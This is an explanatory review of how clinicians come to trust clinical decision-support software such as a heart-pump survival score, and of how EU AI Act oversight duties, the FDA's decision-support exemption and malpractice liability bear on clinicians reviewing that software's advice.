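| Data | Enough patients, with the same pump and similar care | Real results from patients, and factors such as diabetes and exercise |
| Explanation | Which factors drive the estimate, especially if it contradicts their own view | What information about them it uses |
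| Other people | Respected journals and colleagues | Their own medical team |
| Personal belief (a minority) | Algorithms can't yet match an expert | Faith and hope matter more than estimates |

Few of the clinicians worried about black-box algorithms. They cared much more about which patients the data came from than about how the algorithm processed it. Kostick-Quenet and colleagues call the first "source" explainability and the second "functional" explainability. Developers who add a heat map or a description of the algorithm may therefore be providing information that few clinicians want.

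Their interest in the data was sensible. The project later adopted the HeartMate 3 Risk Score, which predicts survival from facts such as age, previous heart surgery and blood sodium. According to *Current issues of destination therapy in Japan*, the trial behind that score left out patients with poor kidney function or low levels of the blood protein albumin. A doctor with such a patient has good reason to discount the score, however well it predicts survival in others. Results can also vary between hospitals. *Association of global and disease-specific health status with outcomes* reports that the score for an older pump had a c-statistic of 0.56 at one hospital and 0.70 at another for death within 90 days. (The c-statistic is the same measure as the AUROC used for sepsis models, so 0.5 is guessing.)

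The physicians' minimums for accuracy are harder to defend. One physician called 0.70 to 0.75 a bare minimum for telling a patient what to expect. *Risk Factors and Prediction Models for Early and Long-Term Mortality*, a recent analysis of 22,467 recipients, produced a score for predicting death within 90 days. The score reached only 0.67 in testing, so this physician would reject it.

A c-statistic can be low even if every forecast is correct. Suppose half of a hospital's patients have a 10% risk of dying and the other half have a 20% risk, and a model predicts each patient's risk exactly. Two-thirds of the patients who die will come from the higher-risk half, but so will 47% of those who survive, so the model's c-statistic is only 0.60. Heart-pump teams have already turned away many of the patients with the worst prospects, so the remaining patients' risks may be quite similar. A patient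 who hears "20%" needs to know whether about 20% of such patients die, which the c-statistic doesn't measure.

These interviews show which reasons people find persuasive but can't show how they will behave. The calculator was still hypothetical, and 17 of the 18 patients already had a pump, so the study included almost no patients who were still deciding or had refused one. Kostick-Quenet and colleagues warn that stated trust can differ from reliance, as it did for the radiologists in Gaube and colleagues' study, who rated AI-labelled advice lower but didn't measurably follow it less.

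### Five years with a risk calculator

The same research group then followed the HeartMate 3 score from design into routine use. The score estimates a patient's chances of surviving one and two years, with and without the pump. *A Multi-site Study of Clinician Perspectives* (Dexter, Kostick-Quenet and Blumenthal-Barby, 2025) reports 76 interviews with 20 cardiologists and 14 nurse coordinators at six US centres between 2020 and 2024.

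At first many of the cardiologists doubted the score. They said they had no time to enter data, that the data set was small, and that no calculator could predict an accident during surgery. One pointed out that the score contained nothing new, because clinicians already knew the factors it used. A validation study in a respected journal didn't settle their doubts. They became more willing to use the score after colleagues they respected endorsed it at conferences, and more comfortable with it after their own teams had used it. Several months into routine use, most said its predictions were accurate.

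The cardiologists can't have learned this from patient outcomes, because the score predicts survival at one and two years, and after several months no new patient had reached the one-year mark. Unless they had also checked the score against earlier patients, they were probably judging whether its estimates matched their own, which would not reveal errors common to both.

Waiting a year to check a score against actual deaths wouldn't help a small centre much. The smallest hospital in Yang and colleagues' study implanted about 40 pumps a year. If a score predicts that 10% of those patients will die within a year, the team expects four deaths. If the true risk is 20%, there is still about a one-in-six chance that the team will see five deaths or fewer and conclude that the score works.

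Convenience mattered as much as belief in the score. The coordinators already used a decision aid when they taught patients about the pump, and one said the score added only two or three minutes. Each centre could decide how to fit the score into its routine. Most of the cardiologists had wanted to give patients the results themselves, but as time ran short they passed the job to the coordinators. One cardiologist planned to check the first ten scores and then stop. That saves time, but the person best placed to recognise an implausible estimate may never see it.

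At one centre, use of the score stopped because a coordinator declined to tell patients their estimated survival, which she considered outside her role. A developer who saw only the usage figures might have blamed distrust among clinicians and tried to make the score more accurate, which would not have helped. Interviews are a good way to find this kind of problem.

The interviews are weaker evidence of how opinions changed, because half of the clinicians gave only one. Two of the three researchers had helped to build the decision support, and the cardiologists had agreed to act as its local champions, so the study may have missed doctors who disliked it. The score was also simple enough for a cardiologist to recognise every factor in it, so their eventual acceptance may not extend to a black-box model.

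### A national survey

Surveys include doctors who never volunteered to promote a tool. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) covered 1,692 US physicians in January and February. According to its summary, more than 80% use AI professionally, but that figure includes 9% who weren't sure which tools their practice offered, and 72% reported at least one use. The most common use was summarising research and standards of care (39%), while 17% used AI to help with diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024.

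The survey's closest question to over-reliance was about losing skills. Seventy percent were somewhat or very concerned that AI would erode the skills of students and residents, 40% were concerned about their colleagues, and 28% about themselves. Some respondents may be underestimating their own risk, but a doctor could also reasonably expect a few colleagues to lose skills without expecting to be one of them. Concern about their own skills was more common among early-career doctors (35%) than among those with over 30 years in practice (21%).

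The survey and the heart-pump interviews give different impressions of what persuades doctors. In the survey, 88% rated validation by a trusted body, with continued monitoring, as important for adopting a tool, while only 44% rated use by other physicians as important. The cardiologists in the interviews had a published validation study and still waited to hear from their colleagues. Continued monitoring is a higher standard than one published paper, which may explain part of the difference. Doctors may also report what they think should persuade them and underestimate how much they follow their peers.

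### What the patient sees

Patients as well as doctors see the score from a heart-pump calculator, so clinicians' design preferences can affect what patients choose. The first version of the display gave the chance of dying. The cardiologists asked for the chance of surviving instead, with the figure for survival without the pump shown first, so that patients would see the improvement. They thought other doctors made the pump sound worse than it was. Some also wanted red, yellow and green risk categories, while others feared that red would frighten people.

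Dexter and colleagues wanted the display to be balanced, but they argue that a slightly positive presentation may be justified if patients arrive with an overly negative view. This steers patients more directly than the reflective prompts Kostick-Quenet and Gerke proposed for clinicians, because it favours one answer. It may suit a patient who has heard only about the complications, but it could mislead one who understands and fears them.

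The survival comparison also leaves out how the patient feels about living with the pump. Suppose that 85% of similar patients survive a year with the pump and 40% without it (these figures are invented). If a year with the pump is worth *v* times as much to the patient as a year without it, the pump is the better choice over that year when 0.85*v* is greater than 0.40, or when *v* is above about 0.47. For many patients *v* would be well above that, especially if the pump relieved their symptoms. It might be lower for someone who couldn't bear the cable, the alarms and the dependence, and the doctor couldn't identify that patient from the survival figures, however they were displayed.

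The survival estimate without the pump is probably also the less reliable of the two. Everyone in the trial behind the score received a pump, so the estimate has to come from other patients, who may have differed in ways that affected their survival. One physician in the trust interviews made a similar complaint about data sets that include only people a centre has already selected.

Patients need better information. *Identifying Knowledge Gaps among LVAD Candidates* reports that even after teaching sessions, fewer than 60% of candidates correctly answered questions on topics such as two-year mortality and returning to hospital. In the heart-pump project's interviews, patients and caregivers said that personal estimates could help them understand the illness and prepare for what was coming. They wanted to discuss the estimates with a physician, but physicians were leaving that conversation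 to coordinators. Patients, caregivers and clinicians all raised concerns about relying too much on the estimates.

Better information can change which treatment patients receive without making it fit their values better. Allen, McIlvennan and colleagues (2018), in *Effectiveness of an Intervention Supporting Shared Decision Making for Destination Therapy*, tested a programme to help patients decide about a permanent heart pump. Patients in the programme knew somewhat more, and the choices they reported matched their stated values somewhat better. A survey of satisfied users would have missed the other two results. By six months, 54% of patients in the programme had received a pump, compared with 80% of the other patients, after statistical adjustment. But the treatment they received matched their values no better than it did in the other group.

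When the heart-pump researchers considered a randomised trial of the calculator, their partner cardiologists warned that withholding personal estimates from some patients would be unethical. Those cardiologists already regarded the score as part of standard care, although nobody had shown that it improved decisions. A trial could meet their objection by giving every patient the score and randomly varying whether survival or deaths appeared first. If the researchers recorded what each patient valued before showing the numbers, they could check which display led more often to the treatment that suited the patient.

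## Law and liability: what the rules ask of the clinician

Lawmakers in the European Union and the United States rely on clinicians being able to examine software's advice and reject it. EU law requires the makers of high-risk systems to make this possible and to pass other safety checks. US law exempts some software from device regulation partly because a clinician can review its advice. If a patient is harmed, courts judge the clinician's actions under malpractice law.

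### Human oversight in the European Union

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the provision as it stood in July 2026, lists what these people must be able to do. The right-hand column applies each item to a sepsis alert.

| The overseer must be able to | With a sepsis alert, for example |
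|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits | Know which kinds of patient it often misses |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Remember that a reassuring score may be wrong |
| Interpret the output correctly | Know whether a score of 30 means a 30% risk |
| Disregard or override the output | Give antibiotics despite a low score, or withhold them despite a high one |
| Interrupt the system | Stop the alerts after a faulty update |

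Article 14 of the EU AI Act is unusual for a law in naming a psychological bias, automation bias, which it describes as "the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output". But it requires only that overseers be able to remain aware of this tendency, and Qazi and colleagues' first trial with AI-trained doctors suggested that awareness may not be enough.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the Act divides responsibility for automation bias unevenly between the makers of AI systems and the organisations that use them. The maker must either build oversight measures into the product or identify measures for the hospital to take. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, report serious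 incidents, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk.

"Support" could be the most important word in that list, because a maker can add an on-screen warning but can't give a doctor more time with each patient. The article doesn't specify how much time or staffing is enough.

Hospitals must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. A hospital that deleted them after six months couldn't check a one-year survival forecast against what happened to the patient. The article also doesn't require the logs to record the doctor's initial judgement.

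### Which medical systems, and from when

The European Commission's *Article 6* classifies an AI system as high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by certain EU safety laws, and those laws require an outside body to assess the product. The EU's medical device regulation is one of these laws. According to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, the vast majority of AI medical devices, including decision support, need an outside assessment and so count as high-risk. Some low-risk devices that makers may certify themselves do not count as high-risk.

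Software can also be high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III of the Act, which includes triage of emergency patients. RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* reports that, under the draft guidelines, triage systems may also be medical devices. Article 26 requires hospitals to tell people when an Annex III system helps to make decisions about them, but not when the software is high-risk only as a medical device. The Act therefore requires disclosure for some triage software but leaves Hatherley's question about disclosure open for most other decision support.

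None of these duties applies to medical devices yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed them through a set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which cites delays in technical standards and national assessment arrangements. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, which include medical devices according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Device makers must already satisfy the device regulation, but they don't have to comply with Article 14 until August 2028.

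The Act will cover a high-risk system already in use on the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private clinic could therefore buy a program in 2027 and use it for years without Article 14 ever applying.

The duties may also be reduced before they take effect. The Omnibus lets the Commission limit requirements where device law already has equivalent ones. Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports that the European Parliament's health committee wants to remove duplicated requirements for AI devices. The committee also wants health institutions to have rules on human oversight of high-risk devices, so it evidently doesn't consider oversight redundant.

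### The American exemption

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, took some decision support out of the definition of a device. To qualify, software must meet four criteria:

1. It doesn't process medical images, or signals and patterns from measuring equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a diagnosis, a laboratory result or a guideline.
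3. It supports a health professional with recommendations, without replacing or directing their judgement.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of the recommendations independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

Software that reads mammograms or marks polyps on video fails the first criterion, no matter how well it explains its results. A program that suggests drugs based on a patient's written record could meet all four.

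The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets these criteria. The agency issued the guidance on 6 January, replacing the 2022 version, and made a small correction on 29 January. The FDA commissioner said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) note that the agency made these changes without asking for public comment, which is unusual. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) judges that much of the earlier policy survives despite the changes.

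The full text, transcribed in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), recommends that makers meet the fourth criterion by telling the professional what information the software uses, what data it was developed from and how it performed in validation studies. They should also explain in plain language how it works. The screen should show facts about the particular patient, including which data are missing. In terms of the earlier dispute over black boxes, the FDA recommends both an explanation and evidence of validation.

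One of its examples is a program that reads a woman's records, including her latest mammogram report, and suggests follow-up options. Its makers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites and published summary results. The program still counts as a device because the doctor can't see which inputs it used, whether the test data were independent of the training data, or which variables influenced the recommendation.

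The FDA says in its guidance that automation bias can cause errors of both commission and omission, whereas the EU's wording about relying on an "output" fits a missing alert less well. The FDA also says that urgency increases the bias because the user has too little time to consider other information. The results from the pathologists who worked against a countdown support this only weakly.

Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions therefore fails the fourth criterion. A program that analyses records to detect sepsis and sends an alert is a device. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules against a program that predicts future heart attacks and strokes from facts such as weight, smoking and blood pressure, but it would enforce them if the program predicted an event in the next 24 hours. It is similarly lenient toward software that estimates a patient's risk of dying within 90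 days or a year of a lung transplant. A heart-pump calculator using only ordinary clinical facts might get the same treatment.

Covington notes that the guidance leaves "time-critical" undefined. A doctor in an 11-minute appointment may have no time to check the advice, even when there is no emergency. The FDA's example of a program that ranks cancer drugs assumes that the user has "sufficient time and training" to assess the underlying clinical studies. An oncologist preparing for a weekly case meeting might do that, but a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would need 100 minutes if each assessment took five.

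The FDA has also changed its approach to software that gives a single recommendation. Such software would normally fail the third criterion, but the agency now intends not to enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise qualifies. An article in the National Law Review observes that the guidance doesn't specify how the agency will judge whether only one option is appropriate. A maker may believe that its program shows one option only when no other is appropriate, but the program will sometimes be wrong, and the doctor would then see no alternative on the screen to prompt a second thought.

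The fourth criterion also concerns the software's purpose rather than what its users do. Even if a maker supplies every document the FDA recommends, doctors may never open them. The FDA says in its guidance that some developers may need usability testing, but a doctor who fully understands the screen can still accept a wrong answer.

### When the patient sues

A patient who sues for malpractice generally has to prove that the doctor's care fell below the standard expected of a competent doctor in the same field and that this caused an injury. Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019) applied this test to AI advice under US law in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*. Liability depends in large part on whether the advice matched standard care, for instance whether the software suggested the usual dose of a cancer drug or a much higher one.

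| Advice and response | Advice matched standard care | Advice departed from standard care |
|---|---|---|
| Right, followed | No injury, so no liability | No injury, so no liability |
| Right, rejected | Injury, probably liable | Injury, probably not liable |
| Wrong, followed | Injury, probably not liable | Injury, probably liable |
| Wrong, rejected | No injury, so no liability | No injury, so no liability |

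In both cases where the doctor is probably liable, the doctor departed from standard care. The legally safest course is therefore to give standard care regardless of the software's advice, and to use the software only to confirm it. Price and colleagues point out that this loses much of the software's benefit, since advice can improve a decision only when it differs from what the doctor would have done.

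The table assumes that correct advice leads to a good outcome, but a patient can receive the best possible treatment and still die, and the family may sue. It also assumes that standard care stays the same. Once most competent doctors consult a system before prescribing, a doctor who ignores it may fall below the standard for that reason alone.

A hospital may also be liable for choosing bad software or failing to train its staff, and the software's maker may be liable for selling a defective product. But as with moral responsibility, their liability doesn't automatically clear the doctor.

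### What mock jurors decided

In US malpractice trials, a jury often decides whether the doctor's care was reasonable. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked a representative sample of 2,000 US adults to act as jurors. Each person read one of four stories in which an AI system recommended either standard or nonstandard treatment, a doctor accepted or rejected the recommendation, and the patient was harmed.

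When the software recommended standard care, participants judged doctors who accepted the advice more favourably than those who rejected it, as the legal analysis predicts. When it recommended nonstandard care, doctors who rejected the advice and gave standard care were not better protected, contrary to the analysis. Participants seem to have given doctors some credit for following the software as well as for following normal practice, so accepting unusual advice may be less risky for doctors than the table suggests.

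Radiology is a harder case because there may be no guideline to follow. The dispute is often over whether a competent radiologist would have seen a faint abnormality, and a mark from the software could persuade a jury that it was visible. Bernstein and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*. They gave 1,334 US adults a story about a radiologist who missed either a brain bleed or a cancer. The mistake was the same in every version, but the AI's role varied.

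| | Sided with the patient, brain bleed | Sided with the patient, cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI found it, radiologist disagreed | 72.9% | 78.7% |

Overruling a correct AI counted against the radiologist, and making the same mistake as the AI gave little protection. The small differences between the first two rows could easily be due to chance.

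Judging the third radiologist more harshly is partly reasonable, because that radiologist had a warning. But the participants already knew the warning was correct, and they couldn't see how many false alarms the radiologist had rightly dismissed that month. When software marks many harmless shadows, dismissing most marks is part of the job. Some participants also learned the AI's error rate, and those who read that its positive findings were often wrong were less inclined to side with the patient, most clearly in the brain-bleed case. The validation results that the FDA wants makers to disclose could therefore help a doctor in court as well as in the clinic.

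The participants in these experiments read short stories and answered alone, whereas real juries hear expert witnesses, receive instructions from a judge and discuss the case before deciding. The percentages therefore don't predict how often doctors would lose. The differences between versions of a story are more informative, though expert testimony might reduce them. Every radiologist in the stories had missed something, so the radiology results don't show how jurors would treat a doctor who followed a false alarm and ordered a harmful test.

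### How fear of blame distorts the decision

A doctor's own legal risk can be put in the same form as the treatment threshold. Let *F* be the legal cost the doctor expects from following advice that proves wrong, and *R* the cost of rejecting advice that proves right. A doctor who cared only about being sued would follow the advice when the probability that it is right exceeds

*F* / (*F* + *R*)

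The threshold that best serves the patient follows the same formula, with the two harms in place of the two legal costs. The two thresholds match only if the legal costs are in the same proportion as the harms, and nothing in malpractice law ensures that they are.

Suppose software marks a spot on a mammogram. If missing a cancer is 20 times as bad for the patient as an unnecessary recall, she should return for more tests when her chance of cancer exceeds about 5%. But a radiologist who thinks that dismissing a true mark is 99 times as dangerous legally as following a false one will recall her at any chance above 1%. Women whose risk is between 1% and 5% then have tests that do them more harm than good on average.

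Fear of liability can also make doctors reject good advice. Suppose software recommends stopping an antibiotic earlier than the guideline does, and stopping too early would harm the patient as much as continuing too long. The doctor should stop if the software is more likely right than wrong. But a doctor who decides by legal risk, and expects nine times as much legal trouble from wrongly stopping as from wrongly continuing, will continue unless the software is at least 90% likely to be right.

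These figures are invented, and doctors care about more than lawsuits, but the examples show why a hospital can't assume that legal pressure will make its staff more careful. It pushes them toward whichever choice is easier to defend afterwards, which may be extra testing in one clinic and strict obedience to a guideline in another. Better explanations or more accurate software would not remove this pressure.

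### Will the reviewer catch the error?

Both the EU and US rules give the reviewing clinician an important role, although clinicians accepted much of the wrong advice in many experiments that planted errors. Lawmakers know that one reviewer may not be enough. When a system identifies someone remotely, for example by their face, Article 14 generally forbids acting on the match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. It does not require a second person to confirm a program's recommendation to withdraw a ventilator before a doctor acts on it.

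The regulators' best answer is that they don't expect the clinician to catch every error. Article 14 describes oversight as a way to reduce risks, particularly those that remain despite the Act's other requirements, which include rules on data quality, accuracy and risk management. The FDA's exemption doesn't cover medical images or urgent decisions, where independent review is least realistic.

Imperfect reviewers can also expose a repeated fault. Suppose clinicians notice only one in five of a system's errors but report each one they notice. If the system makes the same kind of error with ten patients, and different clinicians review them independently, the chance that at least one reports it is about 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰). The hospital can then suspend the system, as Article 26 requires if the hospital has reason to think there is a risk. On average, though, eight of the ten patients would still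 have received uncorrected advice. Review also fails to expose errors that clinicians can't see, such as a survival estimate that is too low because doctors withdrew treatment from earlier patients.

This is a good argument for requiring oversight, but a weaker one for the American exemption. Exempt software can reach a hospital without the FDA reviewing its accuracy, so the clinician may be the main safeguard. The exemption makes sense for a program that matches a diagnosis to a published guideline, since a doctor can quickly compare the two. It is harder to justify for a model that weighs dozens of facts in a patient's record, even if the maker clearly explains how the model was built.

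Regulators could test whether human oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of tests, from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether people oversee a system effectively. With a checklist, regulators would confirm that the screen has an override button and that the training mentions automation bias. In an experiment, they would give clinicians past cases with the system's real advice, including known errors, and count how many errors the clinicians corrected.

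About 100 decisions on cases with wrong advice would be enough to measure a correction rate near 50% to within 10 percentage points, if the decisions were independent. The test would also need cases with correct advice, because clinicians could otherwise pass by rejecting all advice. Article 14 does not set a passing rate, so someone would have to choose one.
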